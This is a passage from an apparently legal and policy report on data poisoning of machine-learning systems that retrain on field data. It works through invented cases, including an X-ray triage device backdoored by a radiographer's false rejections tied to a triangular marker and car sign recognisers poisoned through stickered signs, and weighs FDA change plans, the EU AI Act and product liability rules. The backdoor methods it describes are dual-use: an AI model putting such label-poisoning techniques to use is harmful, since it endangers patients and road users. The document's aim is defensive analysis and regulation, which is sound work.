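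China has its own compulsory national standards, GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Their structure resembles that of R155 and R156, with requirements for the maker's management system and for the vehicle.

China controls some updates more directly. Under rules from 2021, makers may not add or update automated-driving functions over the air without approval from the industry ministry. In 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened their supervision of over-the-air updates, including those for driver assistance. A maker of automated cars there therefore has less freedom to decide for itself that a retrained model needs no approval. However, an official examining the model would still need to know about the clips to suspect a backdoor.

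China also wants international rules on vehicle data. In May 2026 two Chinese bodies proposed that WP.29 set up a group on vehicle data security, and offered to supply a basic framework by February 2028. If the resulting rules protect data only against theft and leaks, they will do little to prevent poisoning. They could do more by also requiring makers to check field data before training models on it.

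## Changes approved in advance: FDA plans and the EU AI Act

The invented car maker has to work out for every release whether the retrained model affects the car's approval. Makers of medical devices in the United States can settle much of this question before they sell the first device. When they apply for permission to sell it, they describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker may retrain the model and release the result without asking again.

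The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule. Under both rules, an outside reviewer examines the retraining procedure before the field data exists. The reviewer can ask how the maker will look for poisoned samples, but has no samples to inspect yet.

### What the FDA authorises

US device makers normally have to file a new submission before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a law has exempted changes that follow an authorised plan. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates the December 2024 edition. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance creates no enforceable duties. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

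According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the August edition asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the maker can test. It states whether people or software will carry them out, and whether they will reach every device or only some. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update.
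- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

### An invented X-ray device

Suppose 60 hospitals use a device that examines chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The original version finds 90% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 8% of other images. The device's authorised plan allows the maker to retrain the model on customers' images every six months to reduce false alarms, and allows no other changes.

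The release criteria resemble those in one of the FDA's examples, a patient monitor. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the device finds, may drop by at most two percentage points from the original version.

The training labels come from the hospitals. Anyone who opens an alert can press a button marked "false alarm", and the maker then labels the image as normal. The maker also treats an image without an alert as normal unless the hospital reports a missed case. It prefers the button to the radiologists' written reports because the button works the same way in every hospital.

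Suppose a radiographer at one hospital wants to sabotage the device. Radiographers place a small metal marker next to the patient to show which side is left, and this one starts using a triangular marker on every image. Over six months the device raises 30 correct alerts on those images, and the radiographer rejects them all. The maker retrains the model on 60,000 images, and the model learns that a triangle means no collapsed lung. Nobody knows whether 30 images would be enough to teach it this, but the example assumes they are.

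The new version passes its tests, and all 60 hospitals receive it in September. In November, a triangular marker appears in the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung. The device raises no alert, and the image waits in the ordinary queue for hours.

The maker did not have to tell the FDA about the September update before releasing it. The plan listed the change and the maker followed the protocol, so the maker only had to document the update in its quality system. If the maker later submits another change for review, the FDA will want a summary of earlier updates, but it does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

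### The description of modifications

A narrow description limits what a maker may change on purpose. The FDA gives the example of a retrained patient monitor that turns out to predict a crisis before it begins. The maker notices this ability and wants to advertise it, but needs a new submission first because the plan did not mention prediction. A backdoor is also a behaviour that the plan does not mention, but the maker of the X-ray device does not know that its model reacts to triangles.

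The description can help an attacker. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that an update must reach, except for trade secrets. Doctors and patients have good reasons to want this information, but an attacker could learn from it that the maker plans to train on rejected alerts and that the tests will measure overall sensitivity. The maker should therefore assume that attackers have read the summary when it designs its checks.

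### Data management

Data management has the best chance of the protocol's four parts of keeping the 30 images out. The FDA's 2024 edition suggests dozens of questions for a maker to consider. One describes poisoning and concerns the controls that prevent "malicious addition or deletion of data" intended to affect the model's performance.

The FDA gives this as an example under a broader question about unauthorised access to the datasets or their manipulation. A complete answer has to cover people who are allowed to send data, because the radiographer used an ordinary account and a button meant for users. A maker that described only its server access restrictions and its checksums of every file would leave this case out.

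The FDA also asks how the maker will determine the reference standard, meaning its best available evidence of each patient's true condition, and whether it will use different standards for training and testing. This question doesn't mention attackers, but it would be more useful here. The maker of the X-ray device does use different standards, because radiologists read every test image but a single button press can label a training image. A reviewer who noticed this could ask the maker to have radiologists check the rejected alerts as well.

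The maker could have a radiologist check every rejection. Each hospital receives about 120 alerts in six months, of which 75 are false, so the 60 hospitals would normally reject about 4,500. The 30 hostile rejections bring the total to about 4,530. At one minute per image, a radiologist could read them all in about 76 hours and would probably find most of the wrong labels. Comparing each rejection with the original radiology report would take even less expert time, once the maker had obtained the reports.

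Counting rejections by hospital takes even less work. The 30 hostile rejections raise the overall rate only from 62.5% to 62.9%, but the rate at the radiographer's hospital reaches 87.5%. This alone does not prove an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a new X-ray machine can change the format or appearance of images, and such a change might also cause a burst of real false alarms. Someone would have to look at that hospital's images to find out.

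In a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices in general, the FDA recommends that several people label each item independently and that makers plan how to handle incorrect labels. It also asks makers to describe their controls against human error during data collection. Independent labelling protects against sabotage as well as carelessness, provided that the maker applies it to the training images.

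### Retraining

The retraining part of the protocol states which parts of the model may change, what starts a new round of retraining and how the maker will limit overfitting, in which a model memorises peculiarities of its training data. These limits may reduce the influence of a single odd image, but they are less likely to help against 30 images that share a marker, because the training algorithm processes a shared marker in the same way as a real pattern.

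The trigger for a retraining round affects the attacker's timetable. The FDA mentions three possibilities: a certain amount of new data, a change in the data over time (drift), or a fixed date. If the maker retrains whenever it detects drift, a wave of false rejections could look like drift and start a round early, leaving less time for inspection. An attacker cannot influence a fixed date in this way but can easily predict it.

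### Performance evaluation

The maker tests the new version on 2,000 images, 400 of which show a collapsed lung, from five other hospitals. The developers have no access to these images. The FDA recommends this separation, which it calls sequestration, and generally wants test data from different sites than the training data. It also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which helps catch gradual deterioration.

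Sequestration keeps the measurement reliable. The score would mean little if the developers had tuned the model on the test images, or if the test labels had come from the same button. But keeping the test images apart does not clean the training images. It can even hide the backdoor, because the test images come from the five other hospitals, which don't use triangular markers, so the test contains no trigger.

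The calculation shows how many triggers the test would need. If a share *t* of the images with a collapsed lung contain the trigger, the device finds a share *S* of the others and none of those with the trigger, then

measured sensitivity = (1 − *t*) × *S*

The new version still finds 90% of collapsed lungs when there is no triangle in the image, and its false-alarm rate has fallen from 8% to 6%. It passes if its measured sensitivity is at least 88%.

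| Triangles among the 400 test images with a collapsed lung | Measured sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | Pass |
| 2 | 89.6% | Pass |
| 8 | 88.2% | Pass |
| 9 | 88.0% (just below the limit) | Fail |
| 20 | 85.5% | Fail |

The update would meet its criteria even if the test set contained eight triangles and the model missed all eight patients. These figures leave out sampling error, which would make a real result less clear-cut.

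The FDA's draft describes an accidental version of the same problem. Doctors often photograph a suspected melanoma next to a ruler, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. If the test photographs also pair rulers with melanomas, the model can score well by relying on the ruler. A tester can expose this mistake by showing the model a harmless mole beside a ruler. The maker of the X-ray device could likewise add different markers to test images and see whether the model's answers change.

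This fits well with the FDA's question about which challenging cases the maker will evaluate. It is also more practical than guessing every sticker someone could put on a road sign, because a chest X-ray contains a limited range of foreign objects, such as markers, tubes, electrodes and jewellery. A saboteur could still choose something the testers left out, such as an unusual tilt of the patient.

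### Update procedures

The fourth part of the protocol, which covers the release and what follows it, should describe how the maker will inform users, monitor performance and, if necessary, return devices to an earlier version. The X-ray device finds most collapsed lungs as well as before, so a monitor that tracks overall sensitivity would probably raise no alarm after November. A monitor that checked every missed case for a common feature might reveal the triangle after a few misses.

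This part becomes much more valuable once the maker knows about the triangle. The maker can restore the previous version, and hospitals can use each version's identifier to tell which one analysed a given image. The FDA also asks whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through an updated model and tell users if the new results would have made a clinical difference. After a backdoor is discovered, such a rerun could identify patients whose images should have raised an alert. It would help more with a device that looks for slow-growing tumours than with this one, because a collapsed lung usually becomes apparent within days.

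A rerun is possible only if the hospital or the maker has kept the images. The 2024 edition refers to a rule that makers must keep their records for the expected life of the device or two years, whichever is longer. It doesn't specify whether these records include every training image, so a maker that wants to trace poisoned samples should state in its plan that it will keep them all.

### The impact assessment

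A maker can consider poisoning in the impact assessment, before any field data exist. The FDA asks this part to cover the risks of each change, including harm and unintended bias, and how the protocol limits them, but it doesn't specifically ask about attacks. If the maker of the X-ray device had listed the risk that a user may reject correct alerts on purpose, it would have needed a matching control in the protocol, and the FDA could have judged whether that control was good enough.

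The requirement to assess changes in combination is useful too. Suppose the plan also let the maker accept images from portable X-ray machines in outside clinics. A reviewer considering this change alone would mainly ask about image quality. Combined with training on rejected alerts, the change would give a much larger group of people access to the training set.

### Whether a poisoned update breaks the plan

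After November, lawyers might disagree about whether the plan covered the September update. The FDA considers a change consistent with a plan if the plan lists it and the maker carries it out according to the protocol. The September update met both conditions, so on this reading the maker didn't need to file a new submission.

However, the FDA gives "data management or re-training failure" as an example of a deviation, and accepting 30 false labels could arguably count as such a failure. That probably depends on what the protocol required. The maker deviated from the protocol if it required radiologists to confirm every label, but not if it required only that the maker use the button.

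A vague protocol is therefore legally safer for the maker but worse for patients. The FDA has to correct for this when it reviews the plan, because it may not see the data later.

### Automatic and local updates

The FDA's guidance also covers updates that software carries out without a human decision, which the agency calls automatic updates or continuous learning. This category is broader than online learning because it also includes software that runs a fixed test before releasing a new version. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and that these plans are more complex. It adds that makers may find it helpful to set boundaries for what the software may change.

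All the device examples in the 2024 edition are hypothetical, so they do not show that the agency has authorised an automatic plan. The public summary for a particular device should describe its planned changes.

Updating the X-ray device automatically would have made little difference to the test, which the poisoned version passed anyway. But it would have removed the chance for someone to ask why one hospital rejected nearly nine in ten alerts.

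Plans may also allow local updates, in which each hospital's device adapts to its own patients. The 30 hostile images are 1% of the 3,000 collapsed-lung images in the pooled training set, but 60% of the about 50 that come from the radiographer's hospital. Local updates would therefore give the attacker far more influence over that hospital's device and none over the other 59. A maker that chooses local updates needs to test each hospital's device separately, and a single hospital may have too few cases of collapsed lung for a reliable test.

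### Poisoning in the FDA's cybersecurity advice

The FDA discusses poisoning more openly in its cybersecurity advice. The January 2025 draft lists it among the threats to AI-enabled devices, and Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* summarises the definition as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". The 30 X-rays are authentic and unmodified, and only their labels are false. The definition can cover this case because labels are also data, but a reader who thinks of forged images may overlook it.

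Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the defences that the FDA recommends, including checking and authenticating data, anomaly detection, access controls and cryptographic hashes of the training data. Of these, anomaly detection would have had the best chance of stopping the radiographer, if the maker had applied it to each hospital's rejections.

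For details of such threats, the law firm refers to CR515:2025, a report from the US medical instrument association AAMI. The report describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, including poisoning that degrades a model or gives it a backdoor.

In its 2025 general cybersecurity guidance, the FDA asks for risk reports and penetration test results. Hogan Lovells concludes that makers of AI devices should also submit a threat model that covers AI-specific attacks. The maker of the X-ray device could list the false-alarm button in that model as an entry point for attacks.

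FDA reviewers may already be pushing makers in this direction. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and a single USB port. This is one firm's impression, and the firm gives no numbers, but it suggests that a submission that mentions only server security could draw more questions.

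### One attack under two paragraphs of the AI Act

In the EU, the same X-ray device would come under the AI Act as well as medical-device law. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. Article 15 then requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. (The invented car maker is not directly subject to this article, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle type approval.)

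Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, which the Act calls feedback loops. Article 15(5) covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties" on any high-risk system and requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

The X-ray device could have a feedback loop without an attacker. If it misses a faint collapse, a busy radiologist may miss it too. Nobody reports the case, the maker labels the image as normal, and the next version becomes more likely to miss similar ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* discusses feedback loops under non-adversarial robustness, which concerns data changes that no attacker has caused.

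The radiographer's rejections fall under paragraph 5. A maker could object that the radiographer was an authorised user, since the paragraph, read literally, covers only outsiders. The better reading, as with chatbot ratings, is that permission to close alerts does not include permission to change the model. The paragraph also mentions data poisoning without limiting it to intruders.

The two problems can make each other worse. Once the poisoned version is in service, it raises no alert when an image of a collapsed lung contains a triangle. If nobody reports the missed case, the maker labels that image as normal too, and the next training set contains more poisoned samples than the radiographer produced. Checking the labels guards against both problems, so the maker should put one team in charge of it.

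The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that providers should use what they learn from monitoring to improve their systems, and that monitoring is key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. As with field monitoring of cars, this duty also creates a channel through which field data enters development.

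### Predetermined changes under Article 43(4)

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

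It is unclear whether a device with a frozen model and a new version every six months "continues to learn". This matters less under the AI Act than under the Machinery Regulation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the maker planned in the initial assessment, so planned retraining may escape a new assessment either way. Article 15(5) applies whether or not a system continues to learn. However, a maker might argue that a frozen model exempts it from the duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4), even though the loop through missed cases works just as well at six-month intervals.

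The FDA asks whether the maker listed the change and followed the protocol, while the exception in Article 43(4) refers to predetermined changes in the system *and its performance*. The maker had determined in advance that it would retrain the device and that false alarms would fall, but not that the device would ignore patients with a triangular marker.

The September version therefore arguably falls outside the exception. If the backdoor also means that the device no longer meets Article 15, the release was a substantial modification and needed a new assessment. The maker would answer that it had planned the procedure, and that no procedure can predetermine every answer a retrained model gives. If regulators accepted the argument against the maker without limits, any unexpected error could make a planned update count as unplanned after the fact. A sensible middle position would be for regulators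 to check whether the new version breached performance limits set in the documentation. This would give makers a reason to write limits they can test before release, such as "no loss of sensitivity with any common marker".

Both arguments affect what happens once the backdoor is discovered, including who may have to compensate the patient. Neither would have stopped the September release, since nobody knew about the triangle.

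### When the EU duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later date to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The later date applies to the X-ray device unless lawmakers adopt a December 2025 Commission proposal to leave most such requirements to medical-device law.

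A device already on sale when the duties begin may be exempt from them for longer. The Act generally covers older high-risk systems only after a significant change in their design, which its recitals equate with a substantial modification. A maker could therefore launch the X-ray device in early 2028 and retrain it every six months under a plan without having to comply with Article 15.

Makers will also need technical standards, because Article 15 does not specify how many labels to check or how to test for a backdoor. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, including one on cybersecurity. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, and gave the delay as a reason for postponing the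 duties. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Until the Commission lists the one on cybersecurity, each maker has to persuade its assessors that its defences are sufficient, and the assessors may not think to ask about the false-alarm button.

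## Product liability when the product learned after sale

The driver injured in the October crash wants compensation. The person who put up the stickers may never be found, so the obvious claim is against the car maker. Product liability in the European Union is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone at the company was careless.

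The EU's product liability rules, in place since 1985, left it uncertain whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property they do not use purely for work, and loss of private data. Someone who loses only money because a chatbot learned false financial news from hostile ratings has no claim under the Directive.

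It is also the main EU-wide route to compensation for harm from AI. A separate proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). A year later, members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

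### Which cars, and in which countries

The new rules apply to products first supplied after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old rules stopped applying to products supplied from 9 December, so neither set of rules covered a car sold that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Two identical cars can therefore come under different laws. Suppose the maker sells one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, and both receive the poisoned release in July 2027. If both crash at the same sign in October, only the second clearly falls under the Directive. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive supports this for substantial modifications, which make a product legally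 new, but offers little basis for applying it to ordinary updates.

A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and these were due by 9 December 2026. The table combines a late-summer 2026 count from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) with the German law described in A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Other countries may have completed their laws since then.

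| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes*, published on 3 November 2026, lists only Hungary and Croatia as having transposed the Directive. Reed Smith is more convincing on Lithuania because it gives the date and number of the act. Eversheds Sutherland expects many countries to miss the deadline. In those countries, a driver generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as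 they can.

Northern Ireland must adopt the new rules too, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to. The Law Commission of England and Wales proposed similar changes on 8 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026). Under its proposals, courts would also have to consider what a product learned after it was supplied. The Commission's final recommendations are due in late 2027.

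### What counts as a defect

Article 4 makes software a product, whether it is inside a car, on a server or available by subscription. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Mere information is not a product, so a car owner whose camera filmed a stickered sign has probably not supplied a defective component, even though the clip helped to cause the crash.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's cybersecurity and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

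Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as articles do. Read literally, recital 32 would make the maker liable for almost anything a learning product does. Article 7 is narrower because it makes learning only one of several circumstances in deciding whether a product is defective. Under the same article, a product is not defective solely because a better version exists, so the maker's repaired release would not by itself prove that the July release was defective.

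### The maker's control after sale

Under a traditional defence, now in Article 11(1)(c), manufacturers are not liable if the defect probably did not exist when they first supplied the product. This defence would fit the road-sign case very well, because a car sold in January 2027 had no backdoor in its sign recogniser until July.

Article 11(2) takes it away when the defect is due to one of four things within the manufacturer's control:

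- a related service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

Article 4 defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a modification, or if it is merely able to supply software updates. A manufacturer that can send updates over the air therefore keeps control for years after the sale.

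### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company's engineers knew. For products that stay within the manufacturer's control, the relevant period continues after the sale. If a recogniser contained a backdoor that nobody could have discovered in July, its manufacturer may therefore have a weaker defence if researchers publish a way to find it in August.

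Countries may restrict this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A maker could therefore use its best defence for the same poisoned release in Germany but not in Finland.

### Getting at the evidence

The driver cannot see the training data, but Article 9 lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The maker may have to compile new documents from its records, such as a list of all clips of stickered signs. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

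The German law goes further by letting courts also order third parties to disclose evidence, which could include an outside labelling company, although the presumption applies only to defendants. A&O Shearman explains that an independent expert can examine secrets such as training data before the court decides whether the other side may use the results.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker has at its disposal. A maker that deleted its clips before the crash could argue that it is not refusing to disclose anything. But deletion would hurt its defences, which the maker has to prove, because it needs lineage records to show what anyone could have discovered.

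Other presumptions also help the claimant, though the maker may rebut them all. The court presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, or if the product does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. For the patient in the invented X-ray case, a breach of the AI Act's duty to guard against poisoning might trigger the second presumption, once that duty applies.

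If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The Finnish and Swedish drafts omit the word "excessive", which may lower the threshold further.

### Time limits and a dormant backdoor

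A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue expires in any case ten years after the manufacturer first supplied the product. This limit is 25 years for injuries whose symptoms emerge slowly, but the extension does not help someone hurt in a crash.

The ten-year limit matters because a backdoor can arrive late and then lie dormant. Suppose a maker sells a car in January 2027, sends it a poisoned release in July 2035, and the car crashes in October 2037. The limit expired in January 2037, before the crash. But if the release was a substantial modification, a new ten-year period began in July 2035 and runs until July 2045.

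Article 4 first refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

If this test applies, a poisoned release arguably meets both conditions. The car now speeds up in response to a sticker, which is a new hazard, and the maker had foreseen only better sign reading. Oddly, though, under this wording a conscientious maker that had listed poisoning in its first risk assessment could argue that it foresaw the change and that the old period still applies, while a careless maker could not make that argument.

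Continuous learning can restart the period as well. Under recital 40, a product substantially modified by learning counts as newly supplied "at the time that modification is actually made". That rule works for a dated update, but if an online learner changes a little every day, a court would have to choose the day on which the change became substantial. Unless someone saved older versions of the weights, there may be no evidence for any particular day.

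### The road-sign crash

The invented case takes place in 2027. The car was sold in Germany that January, and its driver was injured when it read the stickered 30 sign as 80.

*The claimant's case.* The driver's lawyer has the car's recording of the sign and can next ask the court for the previous release and the July release, then test both on stickered signs. The previous release consistently reads 30 and the July release consistently reads 80, although a person can easily read the number. Members of the public may expect a car not to speed up to 80 in front of a plainly legible 30 sign. The maker supplied the July release as an update, so it cannot rely on the car's sound condition in January.

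The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by blaming the person with the stickers. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when that act and a defect together caused the damage.

The maker's best defence is to argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. The July release did better than its predecessor in every test, and no tester can try every possible sticker.

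The defence's weak point is that the defect was easy to find in the data, though hard to find in the finished model. Comparing each label with the car's own reading would have exposed the poisoned clips, and Gu and colleagues had published their experiment with a sticky note on a stop sign ten years earlier. The defence depends on what anyone could discover, and the Directive does not mention the cost of looking. The defence would be much stronger after a clean-label attack, which this comparison would have missed.

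A claimant who was driving may also be partly at fault, because a driver-assistance system requires the driver to watch the road. A court may reduce or refuse compensation for that reason, so the maker may achieve more by asking why the driver did not brake than by arguing about the science. This argument fails if the claimant is a pedestrian hit by the car, because the driver is then a third party whose inattention does not reduce what the maker owes the pedestrian.

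### A car that learns from its owner

Now suppose that each car's recogniser learns by itself. When its confidence in reading a sign is low, it displays the most likely number, and whoever is driving can correct it with a button. The car adjusts the recogniser's weights immediately and sends nothing to the maker. The owner can switch learning off or reset it.

In March a colleague who sometimes borrows the car puts yellow stickers on several 30 speed limit signs and corrects the car's reading to 80 each time. In October the owner drives past a stickered sign before a bend, and the car speeds up and crashes.

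The owner's lawyer should argue that the car was defective on the day of sale, because the maker sold a safety-relevant system that would learn from anyone in the driver's seat that 30 means 80. On this view, the false lesson in March only exposed an existing design defect. This argument fits both Article 7 and recital 32, and it avoids the question of who controlled the car in March.

*The maker's best defence.* The maker would reply that the recogniser read signs correctly when it left the factory, and that the dangerous behaviour came into being later, in the owner's hands. It only has to show that this is probable. The answer then depends on control:

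| Situation | Does the maker keep the defence that the defect came later? |
|---|---|
| The maker can still send updates to the car | Probably not, since the ability to update is enough for control |
| The car has no connection and the maker cannot update it | Arguably yes under Article 4, but recital 50 points the other way |

Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms among the software that can keep a manufacturer liable, and treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it. A claimant would argue that the manufacturer supplied the learning algorithm. The manufacturer would reply that it did not supply what the algorithm learned after the sale, and that a recital cannot widen an article's definition of control.

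Even if the maker wins the argument about control, it still has to justify the car's design, which is the weak point of its defence. A simple rule could have stopped the car from accepting a correction that raised a speed limit by 50 km/h. If such a rule was an obvious precaution, a court could find that the car was already defective when it was sold, and the defence would fail regardless of who controlled the car afterwards.

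The claimant's own conduct matters more here than in the fleet case. An owner who taught the car the wrong numbers as a joke, or ignored several strange readings in September, may lose some or all of the compensation. The colleague's behaviour would not reduce the owner's compensation unless the owner was legally responsible for the colleague.

The evidence is also in a different place, because the altered weights exist only in the owner's car. They may change again if someone drives the car after the crash, and pressing the reset button would destroy the best proof of the defect. The maker can ask the court to order the owner to disclose the car's memory, so both sides have reason to preserve it at once.

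The owner does not become a manufacturer by teaching the car. A rental company might become one if its customers' corrections substantially modified a car outside the original maker's control and the company then rented it out again. Article 8 treats a business that supplies such a modified product as the product's manufacturer.

### A defect, or the act of an outsider?

The hardest legal question is whether a product becomes defective by learning from hostile data during ordinary use. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) summarises the Directive as meaning that a hacker's exploitation of a vulnerability does not reduce liability. That is correct, but Article 13 applies only if the product is defective, so it cannot settle whether a model that learned from a saboteur is defective.

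Lawyers for the maker could compare the attacker to someone who cuts a car's brake lines, which makes the car dangerous but does not make it a defective product. They could add that the attacker exploited no programming error. If someone replaces a 30 speed limit sign with a genuine 80 sign, the sign will deceive a human driver too, and the public cannot expect a machine to do better. They could also argue that strict liability would otherwise make the maker an insurer against crime on public roads.

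Lawyers for the driver would instead compare the poisoned clips to broken glass that a saboteur puts into jars of baby food at the factory. The jars are defective when they reach the shop, however good the factory's security was. The clips reached the recogniser before the maker supplied the July release, so every car with that release has the same fault. The maker chose to learn from public roads and profits from doing so, while the driver had no say in it.

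The baby-food comparison fits the fleet case better than the brake-line comparison, in which an attacker damages one car after the maker has supplied it. In the fleet case, the maker itself built the damage into an update and sent it to 200,000 customers, so a court would have good reason to call the July release defective. The baby-food comparison is also consistent with viewing the pipeline as a system of its own.

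The comparison with brake lines is much closer for the car that learns from its owner, because someone interfered with one car after its sale and the maker took no further step. The claimant must then rely on the argument about design, and success depends on how much protection against harmful teaching the public is entitled to expect. A court might expect a great deal of protection in a system that controls a car's speed but very little in one that recommends music.

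No court has applied the Directive to this question, because it does not cover products supplied before 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report on the German technology site ifun.de, notes that courts have yet to decide when software errors justify compensation. Under Article 19, countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database.
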